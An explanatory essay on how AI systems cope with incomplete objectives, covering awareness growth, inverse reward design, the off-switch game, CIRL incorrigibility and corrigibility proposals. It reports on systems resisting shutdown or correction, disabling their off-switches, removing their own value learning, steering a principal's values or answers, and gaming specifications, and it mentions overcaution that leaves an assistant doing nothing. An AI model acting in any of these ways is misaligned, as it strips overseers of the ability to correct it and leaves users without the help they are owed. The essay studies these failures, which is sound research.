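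Whether a new discovery reveals a gap in the list also depends on how broadly the list states its ends. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She is considering releasing a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus, when she sees a moth land on a native plant and realises that it might become a pest itself. Her objective already covers this, so her list was complete even though she had overlooked a possibility. If she had written down only "get rid of the prickly pear", the list would have had a gap as well. The people who decided to build Iceland's first hydropower plant, in 1904, didn't consider the climate. If their list mentioned only cost and reliability, it probably left out something they would have cared about had they known the facts.

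The principal now prefers the train because her *values have changed*. A year ago she could have known everything about emissions and still have flown. Last year's list was complete in this respect for the values she had then, but it is now out of date. It was incomplete only if a complete list must include whatever she will later come to want, and hardly any list could meet that standard.

All three reach the assistant as new requests, so it may not be able to tell them apart. It could ask whether she would have wanted the same thing last year if someone had described it to her. Her answer would be useful but not fully reliable, since people poorly remember what they used to care about. Some cases are also borderline. Someone who reads about emissions and gives up flying may have discovered what she cared about all along, or the reading may have changed her.

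The difference still affects what the assistant should do next. If the assistant keeps discovering objectives she already had, its original questions were probably poor and it should ask better ones. If her values keep changing, better questions last year wouldn't have helped, and the assistant needs to ask again from time to time.

### Making room for a new possibility

When someone thinks of a new explanation for the traveller's choices, the assistant has to give it some probability, taken from the explanations it already had. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't cover this, because it only removes possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed a rule for cases where the set of possibilities grows.

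In their model, a person knows of some acts and some consequences, and a state of the world assigns one consequence to each act. Suppose a traveller knows of two hotels and two consequences, a good night and a bad night. There are then 2² = 4 states. If she learns of a third consequence, such as not reaching her room, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If she instead learns of a third hotel, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two. Philosophers call adding states *expansion* and splitting them *refinement*.

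The rule is that growing awareness leaves the ratios between old probabilities unchanged:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose that before the discovery the assistant assigns a probability P of 0.6 to "wants a low price", 0.3 to "wants a high rating" and 0.1 to "wants to arrive early". It then learns that some guests avoid stairs and gives "wants to avoid stairs" a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the old explanations after the discovery, P⁺, are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, which are still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the model so that a discovery can also rule out states that once seemed possible.

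The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new objective should get, but old evidence can help. For example, the traveller's ten earlier hotel choices strongly support "avoids stairs".

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) shows that the ratio rule cannot hold in general. Suppose you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. "Bob" and "a tenant" had equal probabilities, so by the ratio rule they must stay equal, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. Applying the rule only to statements that exclude each other doesn't help, because "landlord" must then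 stay equal to both "a tenant" and "Bob", which makes those two equal again.

A sensible person would lower the probabilities for the landlord and Bob equally, perhaps to 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. But Mahtani's second case has the same structure and a different answer. You give a fair coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads and a 0.5 chance of landing tails, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, and only the lion should lose probability. Since the starting probabilities were the same in both cases, no rule based only on them can give the right answer in both. Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't consciously considering, which show in how surprised they would be, and that these attitudes supply the information missing from the starting probabilities.

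An assistant can face the same choice. Suppose it gives equal probabilities to "price matters most to her" and "comfort matters most to her", and the only kind of comfort it knows about is the hotel rating. Then it learns that avoiding stairs is another kind of comfort. If it gave comfort a probability of one half only because comfort was one of two candidates anyone had suggested, the case resembles the singer, and the total probability of comfort should probably rise. If it did so because surveys show that half of all guests put comfort first, the case resembles the coin, and the probability given to stairs should come only from the hotel rating's share.

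Steele and Stefánsson found further counterexamples. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that they are planning your surprise party. An affair becomes less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although both possibilities were on your list from the start. They argue that the ratio between the two old probabilities is sure to stay fixed if the new possibility favours neither old one and both remain as probable as before, given how things used to look. They acknowledge that the result follows logically from these conditions, so this describes the easy cases more than it provides a rule. They doubt that any general rule for preserving old beliefs exists.

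Others are more hopeful. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes treating awareness growth in two stages, in which an agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its beliefs to cover it. Roussos thinks Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first stage. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle awareness growth if becoming more aware means getting better at telling possibilities apart.

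The weights on a list of objectives raise a similar problem. When step-free access joined the traveller's list as a fourth attribute, the other three weights shrank in proportion, which is the ratio rule applied to weights. With a weight of 0.08 for step-free access, package A gets 0.672 and the step-free package B gets 0.678, so B wins. But suppose the hotel rating had a weight of 0.2 partly because the traveller used it as a rough sign that a hotel would be easy on her knee. The 0.08 should then come out of the rating's weight alone. A now gets 0.682 and B gets 0.674, so the assistant books A, the hotel with steps. Adding an omitted objective may therefore require reconsidering the old ones.

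Nobody can plan for a particular discovery, but people can expect to discover something. Steele and Stefánsson model this with a modest catch-all, which stands for whatever a person suspects she has missed, not everything she has missed. They argue that her current probabilities should equal the average of those she expects to have once she is more aware. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up giving sunshine a probability of 0.6 or 0.2, she should give it 0.4 now. Karni and Vierø (2016) go further and assign a utility to consequences that nobody can yet describe and that may not exist.

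### When an objective loses its meaning

New knowledge can also affect an objective already on the list. An agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a new model that has no such things, it can't tell which outcomes satisfy the goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*.

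De Blanc's example is a system that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the system then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes how a system might behave after such a change. In its example, programmers train a system to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system later develops a nuclear model containing protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic atoms. It may then find no carbon anywhere and become indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely, so its actions would depend on the tiny remaining probability that carbon atoms are basic after all.

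De Blanc's remedy is to translate the new model into the old one and apply the old goal to the translation. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five positions. The method looks for a translation in each direction that makes the two models' predictions about the results of moving and about what the agent will see match as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

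The best result of ten searches matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle position was about equally likely to be the old second or the old third. The right-hand end keeps a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect.

The method is less convincing for a goal in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. Nothing in the old goal shows whether 0.5 is right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. He also considers defining goals by the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way and maximises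 a reward signal. De Blanc objects that the designers care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes.

An ontological crisis doesn't by itself make a list incomplete, because every entry is still there, but translating the entries into the new model can expose an omission. For example, a nuclear model distinguishes carbon nuclei by their number of neutrons, and some of these nuclei are radioactive. Someone who wanted diamonds for wedding rings would surely object to radioactive ones, but could not have stated that objection in terms of the atomic model.

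Much more ordinary changes cause similar trouble. Suppose the booking company replaces its records of hotels with records of individual rooms. The entry "a step-free hotel" then no longer matches any record exactly. A ground-floor room might qualify, but perhaps not if breakfast is upstairs. An assistant that knew the entry was meant to avoid knee pain could probably work out which rooms qualify.

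### From a list to a rule

A finite rule can replace an endless list of objectives. "Be at the airport two hours before every flight" gives the assistant an objective for each flight, including those that no airline has scheduled yet, much as "divisible by two" defines all the even numbers. Completeness then depends on whether the rule produces every objective that matters.

The most ambitious rule of this kind is "do whatever the principal would endorse on reflection". It would cover the face-scanning lock before anyone had invented it. It would also keep up with the traveller's new view of flying, if it refers to her present self. The designer wouldn't need to describe the principal's values. Soares compares this to recognising cats in a video, which people can train a system to do even though nobody can write down a formal test for a cat.

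Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, holds that any direct description of what people want from the future would be extremely complex. But he argues that all that complexity is in human brains, so a simple rule might recover it from enough information about people.

If a complete list is one that leaves out nothing the principal would prefer once she knew the facts, the rule is complete almost by definition. But it is hard to work out what the rule requires, and any procedure for doing so can have gaps of its own. Someone has to decide how long the traveller reflects, what she reads and whom she talks to. She might endorse the train after a week with a climate scientist and the plane after a week with her employer's accountant.

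Yudkowsky claims that nobody has proposed a satisfactory fixed algorithm that takes in observations of people, or even a full physical description of the world, and produces either people's true values or a good target for a limited task. His example of a limited task is to develop molecular nanotechnology, use it to make one strawberry and then stop, with few side effects. He sees no strong reason why a rule for identifying such a task should be very complex, but knows of none that works even in principle.

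A system can interfere with the signal it is supposed to learn from. Suppose the rule scores the assistant on price if the traveller answers "cheap" and on quiet if she answers "quiet". Low prices are easier to find, so the assistant would score better if it worded the question to make her answer "cheap". People also make mistakes, especially about complicated matters, and may notice that something has gone wrong only when it is too late to press a button. If the system learns the rule instead of being given it, good behaviour during development is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, unless the learned rule is compact and people can understand it.

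These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't prove that a rule is impossible. A single good proposal would refute the claim. Since 2017, language models have become much better at judging what people would want in a described situation. That helps with describing values, but a system could still gain by influencing the answers, and it remains unsettled which kind of reflection should count.

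*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that nobody can formalise human values as a mathematical utility function. It argues that values are mostly implicit and come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write down such a function, but it is less of a problem for a rule that refers to those mechanisms without describing them, such as a rule to ask the person.

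### Agents that invent their own goals

Researchers call agents that generate their own goals *autotelic*. A simulated robot in a room full of blocks, for example, might decide to stack two of them, then three, and then build an arch. It isn't obvious what could be missing from a list that such an agent writes for itself.

An agent's list of objectives is always complete by the agent's own standard, however short the list, because a goal it hasn't adopted isn't one of its goals. This makes completeness trivial. Coverage is a more useful standard. If the designers want a robot that can build anything possible with ten blocks, they can check which structures it has never attempted. But the designers set that standard, and a missing structure is an omission only because they wanted it.

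Soares discusses a rule of this type that Schmidhuber proposed in the hope of creating curious, creative machines. The agent should look for observations that are new and unpredictable but contain a pattern it can quickly learn. Such a rule could generate endless projects, but Soares points out that an agent could satisfy it by building devices that encrypt very regular data, studying the apparently random output and then revealing the key. The agent would have followed the rule perfectly while doing almost nothing that people mean by curiosity, so the rule left out nearly everything its designers wanted.

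A living thing's goals can be incomplete by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. An animal that never sought water, for example, would lack a goal it needed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces values to organisms' need to sustain themselves by taking in resources and getting rid of waste. It argues that AI systems have no such drive and therefore don't value survival or growth at the expense of others. That conclusion seems too quick, since a system might protect itself as a means to some other goal. But if AI systems have no needs of their own, the standard for a complete set of goals has to come from the people they serve or affect.

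### What the authors of value lists claimed

Philosophers and psychologists have long written general lists of what matters, and they disagree about whether such a list can be complete. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross listed duties such as keeping promises, making up for harm, showing gratitude and not injuring others, but he didn't claim that the list was complete or final.

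John Finnis made a bolder claim in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He named seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thought that any other aim would turn out, on analysis, to be a way of pursuing one or more of them. This resembles a claim of completeness by derivation, but a broad heading can cover an objective without identifying it. "Life" includes health, so it covers the traveller's knee, but an assistant with Finnis's seven goods would still not know to check for stairs. Finnis also later added marriage to his list of basic goods.

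In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, that a just society should secure for everyone up to some minimum level. She treats the list as open to revision. It covers only what a government owes its citizens, so it can leave out many things that people value without being incomplete.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz based his theory of values on surveys in many countries. It originally had ten basic values, which he and his colleagues divided into nineteen in 2012. They regard values as a circular continuum in which neighbouring values have similar motives, so the number of divisions is partly a matter of convenience. On this view, going from ten to nineteen was mostly refinement, like splitting "comfort" into "quiet" and "few stairs", and doesn't show that half the values were missing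 before. A real omission would be a motive that fits nowhere on the circle.

An assistant could use these lists as prompts when questioning someone, much as Bond and colleagues gave students category headings. The prompts can't show that the resulting list of the person's objectives is complete. Ross and Nussbaum don't claim completeness in that sense. Finnis and Schwartz come closer to claiming it, but for categories too broad to determine which booking to make.

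### Supplying more objectives than necessary

Some researchers on systems with multiple objectives suggest reducing gaps in the list by giving a system far more objectives than seem necessary and letting them overlap. An assistant with separate objectives for comfort, rest, health and easy access has several chances to take account of a bad knee, even if nobody thought of stairs. The theory of proxies gives this approach some support, since even a badly weighted objective can prevent an attribute from falling without limit.

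The benefit of having many objectives depends on whether they miss different concerns. Suppose each one has a 30% chance of covering some concern that nobody listed. If these chances are independent, at least one of ten objectives will cover it 97% of the time. But suppose half of all unlisted concerns are so unfamiliar that no objective covers them, while each objective covers any of the others 60% of the time. The average is still 30%, but ten objectives would together cover only about half of the concerns, and so would a thousand.

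Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell that shows how unfamiliar a missing attribute can be. They asked a search algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. In a simulation containing every feature people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced such a circuit. On real hardware, it instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Adding more objectives about the circuit's components would probably not have prevented this, because nobody was thinking about radio.

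He is also sceptical of *patches*, restrictions that people add after imagining a bad outcome. A system that maximises signs of human happiness might build cheap robots with smiling faces. If its designers insist on real humans, it might drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it might stimulate people's brains directly. Each patch blocks one route, and the system keeps searching for others. Overlapping objectives have the advantage of giving the system something else to value, but both approaches still depend on what people have imagined.

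Overlap also causes problems. Three entries that all reflect price will count it three times, which is why Keeney and Raiffa asked for lists without redundancy. Scoring each level v as −e^(−v) and adding up the scores is one way to stop any objective from dominating. An objective that rises from 0, however far, can then add at most 1 to the total, while one that falls from 0 to −3 subtracts about 19. This protects minor concerns well, but a fall in any extra objective can now come close to ruling out a plan, and a system with hundreds of objectives may avoid doing anything useful.

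Listing extra objectives seems sensible when they add little work and someone checks for double counting. However, a long list is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

### Fixing today's values permanently

A system that pursued even an excellent list forever would preserve the values of the people who wrote it. Few people today would want to live under a list from two hundred years ago, and our descendants may feel the same about ours. This danger is called *value lock-in*.

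An AI system could stop itself from learning new objectives without anyone intending it. Soares imagines a system that learns what to value from examples and currently rates smiling robots highest. It can predict that more examples would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer robots. That would be a loss by its current ratings, so if it can modify itself, it may remove the part that learns. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it doesn't resist correction in this way, and in 2015 Soares knew of no complete proposal for building one.

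Steele and Stefánsson discuss when it is rational to restrict your future self's options. Suppose you would rather go to the beach than stay at home, but you expect to prefer staying at home once you become aware of some kind of weather you haven't thought of. Paying now to remove the option of staying at home would be foolish, because your later self will know more. But a father who still remembers the sleepless nights may reasonably have a vasectomy in case he wants another child once the memory has faded. Restricting your options can also make sense if your later self will have fundamentally different values.

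The same reasoning applies to lists of objectives. When the traveller notices an objective she already had or learns of a new kind of lock, her later list draws on more knowledge, so it should replace the earlier one. A change in her values is harder to handle. She may be glad next year that she came to care about the climate, but someone who cares about fairness today might not want her assistant to obey a future self who no longer does, especially if the assistant helped cause the change. A system that always adopts its principal's latest values has a reason to steer her towards values that are easy to satisfy.

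A compromise is to set a fixed procedure for revising the list but leave its contents open, as a constitution does when it allows amendments. The designers could require the principal's consent to each change, a delay before it takes effect, and a record of what the system told her beforehand. This reduces the risk of freezing today's values, but the procedure might also be faulty, so people need a way to revise it too.

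## How a system can act without knowing

Even with a good procedure for revising the list, the assistant still has to decide which hotel to book today. Acting on the objectives it knows may damage one that nobody has mentioned, but if it waits until the list is complete, it may wait forever while the rooms sell out.

The company Aligned AI said that an AI will act much more cautiously if it knows that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving one out can ruin the result. A questioner asked whether such a system would pursue the values it knows and risk hurting people, or wait, and for how long if more values might always be missing. To resolve this dilemma, a cautious system also needs a way to tell which actions call for caution and what would justify going ahead.

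### Reading the specification as evidence

A system can be selectively cautious by considering what the principal had in mind when she wrote the list. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations she was considering, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere.

In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function contains nothing about lava. A robot that follows the function literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest way.

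The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour on the map they have in mind. If the true weights are w*, the probability that Alice writes the function w̃ is proportional to

exp(β w* · φ̃)

where φ̃ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows w̃ on her map, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes's theorem then gives a probability for each possible w*. Since her map has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the true weight of lava makes no difference. She would have written the same function whether lava was deadly, harmless or delightful, so the robot learns nothing about lava from her silence. The coffee robot that trained with an empty cup was in the same position. This method would not have revealed its missing objective either, but the robot would have stayed unsure about full cups.

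Suppose the robot receives a reward of 20 for reaching the gold and −1 for each step. The direct route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. The robot does not know whether each lava square adds −10, 0 or 10 to its reward, and it treats the three values as equally likely.

| Route | Lava adds −10 | Lava adds 0 | Lava adds 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −6 | 14 | 34 | 14 |
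| Detour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The direct route still has the better average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot maximising the average in effect ignores its uncertainty, so they have their robot choose the route with the least bad worst case, which is the detour.

In the simulations, the robot entered lava less often than one that followed the stated function literally, even when it had no indicator for lava, only fifty raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. A system that has to fit everything into existing categories may lose the evidence that something is new.

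The robot also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes something close to the true one. If it described terrain only by red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of those values would express what Alice wants. Similarly, if an assistant's hotel records don't describe entrances, it can't notice an unfamiliar entrance and become cautious.

Even when the method works, caution can make a robot miss rewards. If the unfamiliar squares had been more gold, the robot in the table would have given up 24 by going round them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving it.

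### Why an unsure system lets people correct it

Asking protects the principal only if the system accepts the answer, including an order to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system has a reason to accept it. In the paper, a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's utility is considering an action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

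In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through a hotel example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. She knows her own preference and, if asked, answers accordingly.

| The assistant's choice | She wants the hotel (60%) | She doesn't (40%) | Expected value |
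|---|---|---|---|
| Book immediately | 30 on average | −20 on average | 10 |
| Propose it and accept her answer | 30 on average | 0 | 18 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting her decide is worth 8 more than booking, because it avoids a 40% chance of an average loss of 20. The same reasoning applies whenever the action might be either good or bad for her and she chooses correctly, even if the assistant is confident. If the value lies between −10 and 90, the assistant can be 90% sure that she wants the hotel, but booking is worth 40 and letting her decide is worth 40.5.

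This argument works well for missing objectives because the assistant doesn't need to know why she might refuse. She can look at a photograph of the entrance and say no, even if the assistant has no attribute for steps.

It depends, though, on the assistant being unsure and on her answering well. If a robot is certain what a person wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that letting her decide is optimal only if she never makes a mistake. Sometimes a robot should override people. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

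### Being wrong about completeness

A system that wrongly believes its list of objectives is complete poses a risk beyond the omission itself, because it may act without asking. Suppose a hotel is worth 30 to a traveller if she cares only about price, arrival time and rating, but −20 if she also needs to avoid its stairs. When asked whether to book, she gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. An assistant that is certain its list is complete books without asking, while one that allows a 10% chance that something is missing asks her and accepts her answer.

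| | Nothing is missing | The list omits stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain assistant | 30 | −20 |
| Doubtful assistant | 29.4 | −0.4 |

Both assistants have the same omission in the right-hand column, but only the certain one does much harm. Doubt lowers the result by 0.6 when nothing is missing and raises it by 19.6 when something is. With these numbers, an assistant stops asking once it puts the chance of an omission below about 3%. A system can easily fall below that threshold by mistake, since it can become 99.9% sure of a wrong explanation after ten hotel choices.

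Neth finds a similar threshold in the hotel example. When the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the hotel and her answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, it books without asking. It would still be willing to hear her answer, but at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel no matter what she said. People mislead others and themselves about their preferences, so an error rate above 1.2% is plausible.

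Overriding her may be reasonable if the assistant's initial probabilities are sensible. But the assistant was made uncertain about her preferences because nobody could write them down correctly, and Neth thinks getting those probabilities right is presumably just as hard.

### When the model leaves out the reason for a refusal

A system can also be unsure and still have no reason to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a system learns a person's reward function by interacting with her. In one example, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which value is correct. In a tenth of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the system believes the risky action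 is worth either 2 or 54.

The faulty system doesn't know which of those values is right, and it treats her orders as evidence. But both values are better than 1, so nothing she says can change its choice. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the system ignores it. The system loses 50 in one game out of twenty, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which outweighs everything it can gain in the others.

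Carey's worked examples all use the flipped sign, but he notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. A missing attribute makes the prior wrong because it gives the true explanation a probability of zero. The assistant that mistook the traveller's dislike of stairs for a preference about ratings might respond to a refusal by offering a higher-rated hotel with more stairs.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which robots that did not account for some relevant attributes disobeyed more than they should have. People could be better off with a robot that obeyed every order. Robots that accounted for extra, irrelevant attributes obeyed more, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. The results favour giving a system too many attributes over giving it too few.

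They also proposed a test for missing attributes. The robot obeys its first few orders and, for each one separately, looks for weights that would make that order the best choice. With the right attributes, it should nearly always find them. If it often fails, an attribute is probably missing, and the robot continues to obey. With a trial period of ten orders, the test improved the performance of robots that lacked attributes without worsening that of robots that lacked none.

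Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Carey describes a system that records two different actions as one. For example, the traveller might always choose a ground-floor room while her assistant records only the hotel. The assistant would predict every booking and pass the test, but it could still book her a room on the third floor.

### After the system has learned all it can

If the system avoids all these errors and keeps learning, its doubt shrinks, and so does its reason to let people correct it. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the AI alignment site Arbital, sets out this objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation to Russell's group.

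In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a system considers three possible goals equally likely to be the right one. It starts pursuing one and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that this goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. If a compromise between those two would be worth 5, and the programmers, who know which is right, could achieve 6 without the system, then shutting down looks better to the system than carrying on.

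But the system could also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. If it expects this to be worth 10, it will resist shutdown. It can foresee this before it has learned anything, so it has a reason to resist from the start. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a related condition from the off-switch research, that if a system can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its switch, learn, and only then decide.

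If one of the three goals is right and the system can identify it, resisting shutdown gives people 10 instead of 6. But resisting is dangerous because all three goals may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that is supposed to serve human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, and it could learn the answer without ever questioning whether people want paperclips. A fully updated system has settled every question its model can express, but the model may leave out questions that matter.

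Arbital also discusses making the system believe that it cannot learn the right goal by watching people. This belief would undermine the system's reason for deferring to them, which was that their behaviour carries information about the goal. And if no evidence could ever resolve its uncertainty, the system would average over the possible goals and act as though it had a single fixed one.

### Keeping some questions open permanently

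Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that some uncertainty about objectives should be permanent. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain sets of ethical principles that most people find compelling. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should treat some outcomes as impossible to compare instead of ranking them all.

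Suppose one principle favours the train over the plane, another the plane over the coach, and a third the coach over the train. Leaving only the coach and the train undecided doesn't resolve this cycle, because the other two preferences together still put the train above the coach. Eckersley proves that a system must leave at least two comparisons undecided to escape such a cycle.

Leaving a comparison undecided avoids the averaging problem because there are no probabilities to average. But the system must still choose how to proceed: do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do more research. Eckersley grants that none of these is ideal. His argument starts from conflicts between principles that people already know. It gives a system good reason to doubt any exact trade-off between speed and price, but no particular reason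 to suspect that stairs are missing from its list of objectives.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses both kinds of doubt in a game where a person signals her preferences to a robot along with any command to shut down. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. If obeying a shutdown command has this kind of priority, the system's confidence in its list of objectives matters much less.

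### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Researchers have looked for systems that accept correction whatever they believe about their objectives. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley frames the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

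It is hard to meet all three conditions at once. Carey shows that a hard-coded shutdown command raises the expected value of the game with the flipped sign from below zero to 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the state in which the button works if it can. Giving a system a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong.

A more careful idea is *indifference*, which gives the system as much reward for shutting down as it expects to earn by continuing. In Carey's version, the system leaves the shutdown button alone if interfering with it would lose even a little reward, but interferes if it would gain a little, for instance because the button's parts are useful for something else. *Ignorance*, another approach in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), has the system act as if nobody will ever switch it off, so it has no reason to prevent shutdown, but also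 no reason to leave its work in a safe state beforehand.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) illustrates why ordinary reward maximisers need such an addition. In its model, shutting down earns nothing, while states that people consider catastrophic still earn a positive proxy reward, so continuing through a catastrophe earns more than stopping. A *lexicographic* system would rank safety first and compare options by task performance only if they were equally safe. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Nayebi with a framework of this kind that provably meets standard criteria for corrigibility without relying on uncertainty about preferences.

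*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies a given goal so that the system accepts updates to it. The method applies to any goal, whereas the off-switch argument applies only to a system that already tries to maximise a person's utility. This is an advantage when the list is faulty. But the transformation does not ensure that people are informed enough to know when to request shutdown, or that shutdown itself does no harm. Both still depend on the original goal. If that goal omits stairs, the system will let the traveller cancel but may never show her the entrance.

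Obedience can also lead to worse results when people are wrong. Milli and colleagues prove that, if a person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by occasionally disobeying. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together ensure a CIRL system shuts down when it should. One is that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily, and another is that the system knows what she has observed. Garber and colleagues show that even an aligned system may resist if it has information that she lacks, and *The Oversight Game* describes this result as directly relevant when a system is more capable than its overseer. For example, an assistant might know that the hotel she has just rejected has installed a lift.

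### Optimising less

A system can also reduce the harm from omissions by optimising less. A quantilizer does this by picking at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of always taking the best one. Suppose one in a thousand of the bookings that human travel agents make is a disaster for some unlisted reason. If an assistant picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of those bookings, the chance of a disaster is at most one in a hundred, even if every disaster falls in that tenth. An assistant that always takes the top-scoring booking has no such limit, because that booking could be a disaster.

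This works without anyone identifying the missing objective, but the agents' usual bookings must already be fairly safe, and the assistant gives up some of the best packages. A one-in-a-hundred risk may be acceptable for a hotel room but would be reckless for a town's water supply. The risk also adds up, since a company making a thousand such bookings could expect up to ten disasters.

### A learner that corrects its own omissions

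Some researchers are more optimistic about systems that learn what people value. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that a sufficiently capable system that starts close enough to human values will move the rest of the way by itself. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same place, just as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs to the river. If this is right, designers need a list good enough to make the system look for what is missing, not a complete one.

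The essay sets three main requirements. First, the system must be willing to change its goals and understand that it can't judge the change by its present goals, because by that standard it would always reject the change. Second, the changes must aim at what people want, so the system must already care about that. Third, repeated changes must bring the system closer to what people want overall, without taking it out of the basin at any point.

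The argument for the first two is that a made object has the purpose its makers intended, or should have intended had they made no mistakes. An AI that understood this would see its present goals as a flawed attempt at that purpose. But an AI could understand the purpose without adopting it, and the essay accepts that a system with no interest in what people want is outside the basin. The claim is therefore strongest for a system whose objectives omit step-free access but which cares about the traveller's wishes, and weakest for one that doesn't care about her wishes.

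The third requirement is difficult because a system can stop finding omissions before its list is complete. Suppose twelve objectives are missing, and four of them never produce any sign that they are missing. If each round of revision finds half of the remaining detectable ones, the number missing falls from twelve to eight, then six, then five, and levels off at four. The system finds fewer omissions each time, just as it would if it were completing the list. If it then concludes that it has finished, it loses its reason to accept correction on the last four.

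Arbital's objection doesn't rule out such a learner. Arbital concedes that designers could let a system improve itself freely if they could write a starting point from which it would reliably learn the right values. The dispute is over whether anyone can write such a starting point, and whether a system with a slightly wrong one would let designers fix it.

### How much caution is too much

Caution can stop a system from asking for approval. Suppose an assistant judges each option by its worst case. A hotel might be worth −40 to the traveller at worst, and she might approve it by mistake 1% of the time, so asking her has a worst-case value of −0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the assistant does nothing, and the same reasoning applies tomorrow. Neth makes the related point that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid free information because it could mislead them. The worst-case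 rule that keeps a robot out of lava can therefore conflict with the argument for letting people correct the robot.

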